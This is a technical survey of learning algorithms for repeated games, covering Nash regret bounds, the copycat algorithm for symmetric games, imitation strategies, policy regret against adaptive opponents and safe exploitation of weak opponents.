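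Suppose the opponent plays right 1 percent of the time over 10,000 rounds. If the player tries each row 5,000 times, the bad row's total is on average 50 lower than the safe row's. Chance moves the difference between the totals by about 100, so the player can't reliably tell which row is bad, and it loses about 50. In general, an opponent who plays right with probability 1/√T causes a loss of order √T over T rounds.

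A player who sees the opponent's moves can focus on the rounds where the opponent played right. In those rounds, the bad row always loses and the safe row wins half the time, so a single win identifies the safe row.

More information about payoffs doesn't make up for ignoring the opponent's moves. Maiti and colleagues' lower bound from pairs of similar games applies to any player who ignores those moves, even one who sees a noisy copy of the whole payoff matrix after every round.

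### Games with one safe action

Some games have a pure equilibrium, in which each side plays a single action and neither gains by switching. The equilibrium is strict if switching always makes the switching side worse off. Ito and colleagues' 2026 paper shows that in games with a strict pure equilibrium, Tsallis-INF has Nash regret of order log T even if the player never sees the opponent's moves. Tsallis-INF is a relative of Exp3 in which an action's probability falls with the inverse square of its estimated shortfall instead of exponentially.

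If the opponent sticks to its equilibrium action, the player faces fixed odds, and its regret is of order S, the sum of (log T)/g over the inferior actions, where g is the gap. Each departure by the opponent confuses the player's estimates, but also gives the equilibrium action a payoff at least c above the value. With C departures, the proof bounds the regret by

361S + 38√(CS) − cC.

The sum of the last two terms is largest when C = 361S/c², where it equals 361S/c. The regret is therefore at most of order S/c, however many departures there are.

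The factor 1/c is necessary if the player can't see the opponent's moves. Ito and colleagues construct 2×2 games where the opponent departs just often enough to make the two rows look almost equally good. In these games, any player loses at least order 1/(gc), or √T if that is smaller.

A proposed variant of the optimistic algorithm, for a player who sees the opponent's moves, always plays the single action with the best worst-case score. Its regret is of order log T in every game, but measured against the highest payoff that a single action can guarantee rather than the value of the game. The two are equal when the game has a pure equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the highest guaranteed payoff is −1, so even a player who loses every round achieves it.

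The regret bound also depends on the opponent's algorithm. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where both sides run Tsallis-INF and see only their own payoffs. Each side's external regret, and so its Nash regret, is then at most of order c₁ log T + √(c₂T), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. If the game has a pure equilibrium, c₂ is 0. Against an arbitrary opponent, the paper's bound is only of order √(nT).

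Zhang compares the guarantees that hold against every opponent:

| Result | What the player sees | Games covered | Order of Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donoghue and colleagues | Own payoff and the opponent's move | All | √(nmT), times logarithms |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Own payoff | Strict pure equilibrium | log T |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Own payoff and the opponent's move | One action secures the value | log T |
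| Maiti and colleagues | Whole noisy matrix and the opponent's move | All | (log T)² |
| Maiti and colleagues | Own payoff and the opponent's move | 2×2 | (log T)² |
| Zhang | Own payoff and the opponent's move | All | (log T)² |

### Lower bounds that remain

No logarithmic bound can have the same constant for every game. If the opponent has only one action, the game is an ordinary bandit problem whose value is the mean payoff of the best arm, so the earlier lower bound of order √(nT) for bandits applies to Nash regret. Tsallis-INF guarantees Nash regret of at most 8√(nT) + 2 in every game with payoffs from −1 to 1, so the worst-case regret is known up to a constant factor.

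Zhang's bound doesn't contradict this, because it applies to a fixed matrix as T grows. In a fixed game with noisy payoffs, Lai and Robbins's argument still shows that any consistent player has regret of at least order log T, so a factor of log T remains between the lower bound and Zhang's result.

External regret can't fall this low. Maiti and colleagues prove that in any 2×2 game whose only equilibrium has both players mixing their two actions, some opponent causes external regret of order √T, even if the player knows the matrix. In their example for rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock about a third of the time and paper otherwise, so paper and scissors earn almost the same and the player can't tell which is better. The opponent gives up far more by playing this way than the player does by not knowing the better action. Any player whose external regret is at most T/10 earns at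 least 0.23 per round on average against this opponent.

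## Breaking even without ever seeing a payoff

Unlike the algorithms of the previous section, which estimate the payoffs as they go, the copycat algorithm of Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz uses only the opponent's moves. In a symmetric game, it keeps the player close to the value of the game against any opponent, including one who knows the payoffs and knows that the player is copying.

Copying makes sense because the game is symmetric, so a player who has played i against j exactly as often as j against i has broken even on that pair, whatever the payoffs are.

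### Two ways of copying that fail

The obvious method, tit-for-tat, repeats the opponent's previous move, and in rock-paper-scissors it loses every round to an opponent who expects it. If the player starts with rock, the opponent plays paper, then scissors, then rock, and repeats that cycle. After 1,000 rounds the player's net payoff is −1,000.

Another method is to choose each move with probability equal to the fraction of past rounds in which the opponent played it. Suppose the opponent plays rock for 500 rounds and then paper for 500. The player ties nearly all of the first 500 rounds. After the switch, the long history of rock makes the player adjust so slowly that it loses about 347 of the last 500 rounds and ties the others. *Playing Games Without Observing Payoffs* uses both failures to warn that a poor copycat may do worse than a player who chooses at random.

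### The copycat algorithm

The player keeps a table of counts, where c(i,j) is the number of rounds in which it played i and the opponent played j. In each round it does the following:

1. For every pair of actions, compute M(i,j) = c(j,i) − c(i,j).
2. Treat M as the payoff matrix of an imaginary game.
3. Play a mixture that secures the value of that game.

M(i,j) is positive when the player has played j against i more often than i against j, so the imaginary game rewards the player for evening out the counts. Here is the start of a match against the opponent who defeats tit-for-tat:

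| Round | Imaginary game | Player's safe choice | Opponent | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all payoffs 0 | anything, say rock | paper | loss |
| 2 | paper beats rock | paper or scissors, say paper | scissors | loss |
| 3 | paper beats rock, scissors beats paper | scissors | rock | loss |
| 4 | paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, rock beats scissors | one third each | any | 0 on average |

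For three rounds the player makes the same moves as tit-for-tat and loses. By round 4 the imaginary game has become rock-paper-scissors, so the player chooses each move with equal probability. If the opponent had tried to lose those rounds, the imaginary game would have been the mirrored version, where this strategy is just as safe.

Suppose the player draws rock in round 4 and the opponent plays paper again. In the imaginary game, paper now beats rock by 2 and the other two wins are still worth 1. The safe mixture becomes rock ¼, paper ¼ and scissors ½. If the player had drawn scissors instead, it would have won, and the imbalance between scissors and paper would have disappeared.

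### The proof

Let F be the sum of M(i,j)² over all ordered pairs. The proof shows that F grows slowly and that a small F forces a small net payoff.

**F grows by at most 2 per round on average.** If both sides choose the same action, M doesn't change. If the player chooses i and the opponent a different action j, M(i,j) falls by 1 and M(j,i) rises by 1. Since M(j,i) = −M(i,j), F changes by

2·[(M(i,j) − 1)² − M(i,j)²] = 2 − 4M(i,j).

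The imaginary game is symmetric and zero-sum, so its value is 0. The player's mixture guarantees at least that value on average, so the expected value of M(i,j) is at least 0 whatever the opponent does. F therefore grows by at most 2 per round on average, and its expected value after T rounds is at most 2T.

**The net payoff depends only on M.** The rounds with i against j and those with j against i together contribute

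u(i,j)·c(i,j) + u(j,i)·c(j,i) = u(i,j)·[c(i,j) − c(j,i)] = −u(i,j)·M(i,j).

Adding this over all ordered pairs counts everything twice, so W − L = −½ Σ u(i,j)·M(i,j).

**Combining them.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. The payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so their squares add up to at most n², and

(W − L)² ≤ ¼ · n² · F.

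The right side averages at most n²T/2. The average size of a number is at most the square root of its average square, which gives

E|W − L| ≤ n√(T/2).

For rock-paper-scissors, this bound is 67 after 1,000 rounds and 212 after 10,000, the latter being 0.021 per round. Feldman's *A Prescriptive Approach for Playing Games* states the same bound as an average payoff of at least −n/√(2T) times the largest entry of the matrix. Every action ties with itself, so only n² − n payoffs can differ from 0, which lowers the rock-paper-scissors bound to 55 after 1,000 rounds and 173 after 10,000.

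No method could do much better in this game. Against an opponent who chooses each move with equal probability, the absolute value of W − L averages about 21 after 1,000 rounds from luck alone.

Ablin and Cohen also derive copycat from Blackwell's approachability theorem. The vector is a table of how often each pair of actions occurs, and the goal is to make this table symmetric. A player who knew the opponent's mixture could reach the goal by playing the same mixture, so the theorem's condition holds.

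### What the bound covers

The player needs no information about the payoffs or the opponent. It doesn't need a list of the available actions either, because it can use only its own starting action and those the opponent has already used. An action that neither side has used has only zeros in the imaginary matrix, so the player loses nothing in that matrix when the opponent first uses it.

The player must know which of its actions corresponds to which of the opponent's, and the game must be symmetric. If the opponent wins all ties in rock-paper-scissors and always plays rock, copycat ends up playing rock forever and losing every round.

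The bound holds on average, so a single match can turn out worse. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, (W − L)² averages at most 3T over T rounds, so the gap between wins and losses exceeds √(60T) in at most 5 percent of matches. For 1,000 rounds, this threshold is about 245.

The bound limits gains as well as losses. Over 10,000 rounds against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, an informed player expects a net payoff of 1,000, and copycat expects at most 173. Against an opponent who always plays rock, V is T. If copycat starts with scissors, it loses once, can win at most once with paper, and then plays rock for the rest of the match, tying every round. Ties leave M unchanged, so nothing in the algorithm discourages them. A W − L near 0 also gives little information about W and L separately. Blum and Dutz study opponents with fixed habits in the same setting. A player who knows the habit beats them in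 nearly every round, but copycat only breaks even.

### Matching the opponent in other symmetric games

Many symmetric games are not zero-sum. The player earns u(i,j) and the opponent u(j,i), and both may do well or badly. But the player's lead, u(i,j) − u(j,i), is the payoff of a symmetric zero-sum game, so the proof applies to the lead. The algorithm needs no change because it never uses payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the two players' totals differ by at most n√(T/2) on average.

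Matching the opponent can still be a poor result. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each cell holds the player's payoff and then the opponent's:

| | swerve | straight |
|---|---|---|
| **swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the opponent always goes straight, copycat soon does the same. Both then earn 0 in every round, while a player who swerved would earn 1.

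Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz avoid such outcomes when the informed player also wants a good result. The informed player alternates between the two actions that together give the highest combined payoff. The uninformed player repeats the other's last move, so the two share that payoff equally over time. If the informed player departs from the pattern, the uninformed one switches to copycat. Their total payoffs then stay nearly equal, so the informed player can't average more than the half of the best combined payoff it was already getting.

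### When simple imitation is enough

Copycat must keep a full table of counts and solve a new game every round. Simpler imitation rules are safe in some games but can lose heavily in others. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove that tit-for-tat never falls behind by more than the largest lead possible in one round if and only if the game is an exact potential game. In a symmetric two-player game, this means that each action x has a strength f(x), and a player who chooses x against y gains a lead of f(x) − f(y) in that round.

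Tit-for-tat is safe in such games because the player copies the opponent's previous action. The opponent's lead in round t is therefore f(xₜ) − f(xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the opponent's action in that round and x₀ is the player's first action. When these leads are added up, everything cancels except the terms for the opponent's last action and the player's first, so the total is never more than the opponent could gain in a single round. In any other game, some cycle of three actions increases the opponent's lead each time they repeat it.

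Every symmetric game with two actions is an exact potential game. So are standard models of public goods and of two firms that choose how much to produce. In chicken, an opponent who goes straight against a swerving tit-for-tat player gains 3 points. To do it again, the opponent must first swerve against a player who goes straight, which gives the 3 points back. If an exact potential game has only wins, ties and losses, worth 1, 0 and −1, its actions can have at most two strengths. Strong actions then beat weak ones, and actions of equal strength tie, a structure that rock-paper-scissors does not have.

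*Imitate if better* is more cautious. The player copies the opponent's last action only if it earned more than the player's own, and otherwise repeats itself. This requires seeing who did better, which copycat does not. In the following game, each entry is the lead of the row's action over the column's:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| **C** | 1 | 10 | 0 |

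An opponent who cycles through A, B and C gains 8 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds. Playing C against B gains 10, and the other two steps lose 1 each. A player who copies the opponent's action only when it scored higher than their own stays at C after reaching it, because nothing beats C, and falls behind by at most 10 points in total.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Unbeatable imitation*, prove that an opponent can exploit this rule without limit exactly when the game contains a generalized rock-paper-scissors, a set of actions in which each one loses to another in the set. Once the player chooses an action in this set, the opponent can win every round by playing an action from the set that beats the player's current one, which the player then copies.

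*Unbeatable Imitation* (2010), their working paper, points out that imitate if better can lose every round even when the game contains an action that never loses. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that beat the other three. A player who followed the rule and started with rock could still lose every round. The opponent could win without playing the fourth action, so the player would never see it and copy it. Blum and Dutz require that every action lose to at least one other, so the opponent always has a winning reply, and imitate if better can lose every round in all the games they study.

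These results are related to *zero-determinant* strategies, which fix a relation between the two players' payoffs whatever the opponent does. If one of the player's actions never earns less than the opponent in a round and another never earns more, the player can enforce equal average payoffs by looking only at the previous round and switching between the two actions to keep the totals level. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2022) shows that imitate-if-better and a strategy of this kind can each avoid falling behind any opponent in a class of games with more than two players, including a public goods game.

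It also matters whom the player copies. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, considers a player who copies someone in the same role in a parallel game, such as a colleague who runs a similar product line. Because the colleague may face an easier opponent, neither tit-for-tat nor imitate if better guarantees that the player keeps up with the colleague, unless each action's payoff is the same whatever the other players do.

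### Games whose state changes

Ablin and Cohen extend copycat to Markov games, in which the players' moves can change the state. They study T matches of H steps each, with S possible states. The player doesn't know the payoffs or how the state changes, though the opponent may know both.

If the game in each state is symmetric, the player can keep a separate copycat table for each one. A match adds at most 2H to the sum of squares on average, and there are now S·n² cells, so the earlier proof gives

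E|total payoff| ≤ n√(TSH/2).

With 3 actions, 10 states and 5 steps, the bound after 1,000 matches is 474, or 0.095 per step. The opponent can steer the game towards certain states, but the player keeps its counts balanced in every state it reaches, so the player doesn't need to learn how states change.

This works because the benchmark is only the value of the game. Regret against the best strategy in hindsight has a much higher lower bound. For general Markov games with unknown transitions, Ablin and Cohen cite a bound of order √(2ᴴT), or T if T is smaller.

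They also prove a lower bound of order n√(TSH), which matches copycat's guarantee up to a constant factor. For a single state, the proof uses an opponent who picks all actions with equal probability. By chance, c(i,j) and c(j,i) then differ for many pairs, and the mismatches add up to order n√T whatever the player does. Since the player never sees a payoff, the proof can choose the payoff matrix after the match so that every mismatch counts against the player. The factor n depends on this late choice, because with a matrix chosen beforehand, a player who also picks all actions with equal probability keeps the average size of W − L to at most √T against this opponent.

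Ablin and Cohen compare three definitions of a symmetric Markov game:

- **Symmetry in every state.** The payoffs in each state form a symmetric zero-sum game.
- **Symmetry for Markov policies.** If the players swap strategies, the expected total payoff changes sign, for all strategies that depend only on the current state.
- **Symmetry for history-dependent policies.** The same holds for strategies that may also depend on everything that has happened in the match.

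The last two are more restrictive, even though they allow asymmetric states as long as the total balances. Suppose the opening moves 1 and 2 lead to one state, and the same moves with the roles reversed lead to another. Even if each state is symmetric, swapping strategies takes the players to a different game. In Ablin and Cohen's example, the total is 1 before the swap and 0 after it, instead of the −1 needed for balance.

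Any game that is symmetric for Markov policies becomes symmetric in every state after a rearrangement of payoffs. In each final state, the payoffs for (i,j) and (j,i) must sum to twice the payoff when both sides play action 1. Subtracting that payoff from every entry makes the state symmetric, and adding its expected value to the previous step leaves all totals unchanged. The same procedure is then applied to each earlier step, back to the first. The rearranged payoffs can be up to H times as large, which weakens the bound, but the player doesn't have to compute them and can run copycat as before.

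Symmetry is an even stricter condition when policies can depend on history. While both players keep choosing the same action, swapping their strategies doesn't change the history, so the match can continue through many states. Once they choose different actions, the strategies could respond differently depending on who chose which action and break the symmetry, unless later moves no longer affect the expected payoff. A symmetric match is therefore equivalent to one that ends when the players first choose different actions.

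## Opponents who react to what the player does

Copycat secures the value of a symmetric game against any opponent. But V, the best expected total for a player who knows the opponent's rule, can be far higher when the opponent reacts to the player's moves. Reaching V may require following a plan from the first round, and a player who doesn't know the rule can make a move that rules out the plan before discovering it.

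### The password opponent

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a secret move, the password, and plays its first move at random. If the player's first move is the password, the opponent plays rock in every later round. Otherwise it keeps playing at random. A player who knows the rule opens with the password, then plays paper and wins the remaining T − 1 rounds, so V = T − 1.

Suppose a learner knows everything except the password. Its probabilities for the three opening moves add up to 1, so it plays at least one of them with probability at most 1/3. If that move is the password, the learner opens wrongly with probability at least 2/3, and after a wrong opening every later round has an expected payoff of 0. Its expected total is therefore at most (T − 1)/3, which is 333 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 999 for the informed player. The learner can reach 333 by opening with a uniformly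 random move and always playing paper afterwards, but no algorithm can guarantee more.

A longer password makes the gap wider. Let the opponent play at random for k rounds and then switch to rock only if the player's k moves match a secret string. There are 3ᵏ strings, so the learner produces at least one of them with probability at most 1/3ᵏ. Over 1,000 rounds:

| Password length | Informed player | Most a learner can guarantee |
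|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 333 |
| 2 | 998 | 111 |
| 4 | 996 | 12 |
| 6 | 994 | 1.4 |

De Farias and Megiddo use an opponent of this kind in matching pennies in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. They say the difficulty is that the player has only one chance to guess and can't recover from a mistake.

External regret doesn't count the 999 wins that the learner missed. After a wrong password, the opponent plays at random, so the best single action in hindsight beats the learner only slightly, by luck.

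### Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma

Low external regret can even prevent a good result. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, show this with the prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum. Each cell holds the player's payoff and then the opponent's:

| | cooperate | defect |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **defect** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

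Defecting gives a payoff 0.4 or 0.2 higher than cooperating, depending on the opponent's move. Each round of cooperation therefore adds at least 0.2 to a player's external regret, so a player whose external regret stays below 100 can cooperate in at most 500 rounds, however long the match. Over a long match, two players with sublinear external regret defect in nearly every round and each earn about 0.2 per round.

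Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating each earn 0.6 per round. Each has external regret of 0.4T, because defecting would have earned 1 against each of the opponent's recorded moves. But the opponent would not have made those moves against a defector. A player who changes one defection to cooperation against tit-for-tat loses at most 0.4 in that round and gains 0.6 or 0.8 in the next, because the opponent then cooperates instead of defecting. Cooperating is therefore better in every round except the last. The best plan earns 0.6T + 0.4, only 0.4 more than tit-for-tat.

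### Policy regret and repeated policy regret

To count such reactions, let fₜ(a₁,…,aₜ) be the player's expected payoff in round t if its moves so far are a₁ to aₜ. The function fₜ includes the opponent's reactions to the earlier moves. Policy regret against single actions is

maxₐ Σₜ fₜ(a,…,a) − E[Σₜ fₜ(a₁,…,aₜ)].

External regret replaces only the last move, so it compares the player with maxₐ E[Σₜ fₜ(a₁,…,aₜ₋₁,a)]. Against tit-for-tat, the two measures rank the players in opposite orders:

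| Player | Total | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.6T | 0.4T | 0 |
| Always defects | 0.2T + 0.8 | 0 | 0.4T − 0.8 |

The repeated policy regret of Liu and her colleagues uses a stronger comparison, because the alternative can be any plan in a chosen class, including plans that respond to the whole history and change over time. If the class contains every plan, repeated policy regret equals V minus the player's expected total. A tit-for-tat player facing tit-for-tat has a repeated policy regret of 0.4.

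The password opponent rules out a general guarantee for this measure. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that no general guarantee exists even when the player is compared only with repeating a single action. Their opponent picks an opening move that the player uses with positive probability p and, if the player makes it, inflicts the full loss in every later round. Repeating any other action loses nothing, so the player's policy regret is about pT. With n actions, some opening move has p of at least 1/n.

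External regret and policy regret conflict less when the opponent is itself a cautious learner. Arora and colleagues consider replacing the player's last m moves, with m well below √T. If the opponent runs Hedge or Exp3, this shifts its probabilities by a total of at most order m√T over the match. A player with low external regret then has low policy regret too. This comparison leaves out slower reactions, such as the opponent changing its action because the player gradually led it to do so over half the match.

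### Opponents who look back only a few rounds

The player can recover from mistakes if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the player's last m moves. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* gives a simple method in which the player divides the match into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and runs Exp3 as though each block were one round. The player repeats a single action throughout each block, then updates Exp3 with the block's average payoff.

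Let R(J) be Exp3's bound on external regret over J rounds. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The term τ·R(T/τ) is the regret over T/τ blocks of τ rounds each. In the first m rounds of a block, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous block, which adds at most m per block to the regret, or mT/τ in total. After that, the opponent behaves as if the player had always repeated the current action. The final τ covers an unfinished last block.

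Since R(J) is of order √J, the best τ is of order T^(1/3) and the regret is of order T^(2/3). Dekel and co-authors proved in 2014 that bandit players can't improve on this rate. Their opponent adds a loss when the player switches actions, which requires remembering only the player's previous move. In rock-paper-scissors with m = 1 and a million rounds, blocks of 56 rounds give a bound of about 107,000, which is 11 times Exp3's bound on external regret.

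This guarantee is useless against an opponent who beats the player's previous move, because the best single action is too low a benchmark. Exp3 can choose among cycles of moves instead. If the opponent remembers one move, the player's expected payoff depends only on its last move and its current one, so repeating some cycle of distinct moves earns within a constant of the best plan's total. With three actions there are only eight such cycles: three that repeat one move, three that alternate between two, and two that run through all three. Running Exp3 over these cycles in blocks of 30 rounds gives a regret of at most about 184,000 over a million rounds. V is about a million against the opponent who beats the previous move, so the player earns at least 0.81 per round on average.

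A player can join a cycle at any time, but some plans are much harder to join because their next move depends on the payoffs they have received. *Chasing Ghosts* (Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz) describes a driver whose route each day depends on how satisfying the previous day's route was. A driver who leaves the plan for a day no longer knows which route it would have reached. With bandit feedback, no player can guarantee regret lower than order T/(log T)^(3/2) against three such plans, even if the player's actions don't affect the payoffs. If the driver could see the payoffs of all the routes, the driver could keep track of every plan and have regret of order √T.

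### Memory carried in the opponent's own moves

The block method fails if the opponent remembers its own last move as well as the player's. Liu and colleagues show this with a larger prisoner's dilemma, in which the opponent has two extra actions, M₁ and M₂. These are the player's payoffs:

| | cooperate | defect | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **defect** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

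The opponent opens with M₁ or M₂. In the second round, it copies the player's first move if it opened with M₁ and plays the opposite if it opened with M₂. It then repeats that second move for the rest of the match. Although it never looks back more than one round, the player's first move determines how it plays from the second round on.

The opponent opens with M₂ if the player is at least 50 percent likely to open with cooperation, and with M₁ otherwise. Either way, the opponent ends up defecting forever with probability at least 1/2. The player earns at most 1 per round in that case and at most 4 if the opponent cooperates, so the average is at most 2.5 per round. Someone who knew whether the opponent had opened with M₁ or M₂ could make it cooperate and earn at least 3 per round by repeating a single action.

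Comparisons with very flexible plans also fail, because a plan that changes every round could give the best reply to every move, and an earlier section showed that no algorithm can guarantee to match that benchmark. Repeated policy regret can therefore stay sublinear only if the plans in the comparison change slowly. Requiring a fixed plan is not enough, because a fixed plan that depends on the whole history can vary its reply with the round number.

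For their positive results, Liu and colleagues assume that memory fades. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of each action after one history must be between 1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1. They give three algorithms:

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise directly | Fading memory, and an oracle that solves hard optimisation problems | Repeated policy regret of order T^0.8 · P^0.2 if the oracle is accurate and the player tracks enough rounds |
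| Change one round at a time | Fading memory | Low regret against plans that deviate in a single round |
| Convert to a Markov game | Limited memory, a minimum probability for every action, and opponents who change slowly | Repeated policy regret of at most εT in long enough matches |

Here P caps how much the comparison plan changes over the match. In all three cases, the comparison plans must change slowly too.

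These assumptions exclude many opponents. The proofs for the first two methods require γ ≤ 1/8 in a game with two players. When L = 0, an opponent who plays rock a third of the time after one history must play it between 29 and 38 percent of the time after every other history. Tit-for-tat fails the condition for any γ, because its probability of cooperating is 0 after some histories and 1 after others. But the Markov-game method allows a tit-for-tat opponent who picks at random in one round out of ten. The updates use the opponent's probabilities after possible histories, which a player who sees only moves would have to estimate.

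### Trying each strategy for long enough

De Farias and Megiddo assume that the opponent is forgiving, rather than that its memory is limited. The player has a list of strategies, and the opponent is *flexible* if the average payoff from following each strategy approaches a fixed value for that strategy, whatever happened before. The expected gap between the average over s rounds and that value must be at most c/sʳ, where c is a constant and r is above 1/4.

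Many opponents with a finite number of internal states are flexible. Such an opponent is flexible if, against each strategy on the list, the match always ends up moving among the same set of states wherever it starts. The password opponent fails this condition because it has two states that it never leaves once it enters either one.

Their algorithm works in phases:

1. In phase i, pick a strategy at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise pick the one with the highest average payoff in the rounds when the player followed it.
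2. On the k-th occasion of picking a strategy, follow it for k rounds.

The growing phases matter because short trials mislead. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, and compare a trial of defection that starts while the opponent is cooperating with a trial of cooperation that starts while it is defecting:

| Length of trial | Average from defecting | Average from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
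| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

These starting points favour defection, but cooperation looks better from the fourth round on. The player learns to cooperate and earns 0.6 per round in the long run.

Against a flexible opponent, the player's average payoff eventually matches that of the best strategy on the list, but the result doesn't show how long this takes. Against any other opponent, the player's long-run average is at least as high as the best average that any strategy achieved while the player followed it. So if a strategy on the list secures the value of the game, the player's long-run average is at least that value.

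### Forgiveness that comes too slowly

Some forgiving opponents are not flexible. The follow-the-leader opponent from an earlier section is an example, because the number of repetitions it may need before it responds grows with the length of the match. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, call an opponent *open-ended* if committing to a strategy forever always leads to the same long-run average, however long this takes. They prove that no algorithm can match the best strategy on the list against every open-ended opponent.

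In this game, both sides choose one of N actions, and the player earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Each strategy on the list repeats a single action.

If a player eventually settles on one of N actions against an opponent who plays at random, it has almost certainly settled by some round τ, and there is an action e that it settles on with probability at most 1/N. Another opponent could play at random until round τ and then respond to e by playing e and to any other action by playing at random. If the player settles on an action other than e, it sees only random moves and earns 1/N per round. Averaged over both cases, the player earns at most about 2/N per round, while always playing e would earn 1.

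An opponent who knows the player's algorithm can exploit a player who never stops switching actions. Whenever the player starts repeating an action, the opponent works out how long the player is likely to continue. It plays at random for that long and would match the action only afterwards. The player would earn 1 per round if it stayed with any action, but it nearly always leaves too soon and earns about 1/N.

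An algorithm may settle in some matches and keep switching in others. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments to show that some open-ended opponent makes every algorithm fall short of the best response by at least about ½·((N − 2)/N)² per round. With ten actions this is 0.32, about a third of the best possible payoff.

### Opponents who know the algorithm

So far the benchmark has treated the opponent's rule as fixed. If the opponent instead knows the player's algorithm and chooses its moves over the whole match to maximise its own payoff, its response depends on that algorithm. The natural benchmark is then the payoff from the best algorithm the player could commit to.

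In a zero-sum game this benchmark is T times the value, because whatever is best for the opponent is worst for the player. In other games it can be much higher. Here are three algorithms for the prisoner's dilemma above, with payoffs for a long match:

| The player commits to | The opponent's best response | Player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm with low external regret | Defect | 0.2 |
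| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate until the last round | 0.6 |
| Cooperating in slightly more than a third of rounds, and defecting forever if the opponent defects | Cooperate until near the end | Just under 0.87 |

With the last algorithm, the opponent earns slightly more per round by cooperating than the 0.2 it would earn after a defection. No algorithm can earn the player more than 0.87, because the opponent can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting.

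The player needs to know the opponent's payoffs to choose well. An opponent who enjoys cooperating for its own sake would cooperate even with a player who always defects, so always defecting would earn 1 per round against it, while tit-for-tat would earn only 0.6.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, ask which algorithms a player can rule out without knowing the opponent's payoffs. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible opponent, up to terms sublinear in the number of rounds T, and better by an amount proportional to T against some opponent. They prove that Hedge is dominated in some games. An opponent who knows the player uses Hedge can profit from its slow adjustment by playing one way for half the match and another way afterwards. Earlier researchers found that a seller in one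 type of auction can use this to leave a bidder with no net gain.

Algorithms with low *swap regret* are never dominated. Swap regret measures, for each action the player used, how much better another action would have done in the rounds where the player used it. If it is low, an opponent can't gain substantially more than by playing one fixed mixture throughout. All such algorithms offer the opponent the same menu of long-run outcomes. They are not the best choice against every opponent, since in the prisoner's dilemma they earn 0.2 against an opponent with the payoffs above.

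A player who knows that the opponent is one of several types can aim for the highest payoff against the worst type. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) give an efficient algorithm that reaches this payoff in the long run without calculating it in advance. The player starts with an optimistic set of outcomes and tries to keep the average result inside it. If the opponent's play shows that this is impossible, the player restarts with a less ambitious set.

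The player can also exploit a learning opponent. If the player knows the opponent's payoffs and the opponent has low external regret, the player can usually earn close to its *Stackelberg value*, the best average payoff it could get by announcing a fixed mixture and letting the opponent respond. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, show that this fails if the player doesn't know the opponent's payoffs. They construct two games that differ only in those payoffs. For any strategy the player uses, there is an opponent with low external regret against which the player falls short of its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games.

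The player needs to know more about how the opponent learns. If it can estimate the opponent's payoffs accurately enough in a number of rounds that grows more slowly than T, it can then announce a mixture and keep its total loss sublinear. Zhang and colleagues show that this is possible when, for example, the opponent has two actions and every adjustment it makes raises its own payoff.

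## Exploiting a weak opponent at limited risk

To exploit an opponent's habits, a player usually has to deviate from the safe mixed strategy, which guarantees the value of the game. An opponent who notices the deviation can then exploit it.

### The price of a guess

Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors suspects that the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The player chooses paper with probability w and otherwise picks each move equally often. If the guess is right, the player gains an average of 0.1w points per round. If the opponent anticipates this strategy and always plays scissors, the player loses an average of w points per round. With w = 0.2, the expected result over 1,000 rounds is a gain of 20 points or a loss of 200. Changing w scales the gain and the loss equally, so if these are the only two possibilities, the strategy gains points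 on average only when the player is more than 10/11 (about 91 percent) sure of the guess.

The exploitability w of a strategy is how much more than the game's value an opponent wins per round by playing the best reply to it.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) studies a player who receives a belief about the opponent's mixture that may be wrong. It compares the player's payoff with that of the best response to the true mixture. The *missed opportunity* is the largest shortfall when the belief is right, and the *risk* is the largest shortfall when it can be wrong by any amount. For example, in matching pennies, the player wins 1 when the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the player puts weight λ on the best response to the belief and 1 − λ on a fair coin toss, the missed opportunity is 1 − λ and the risk is 1 + λ.

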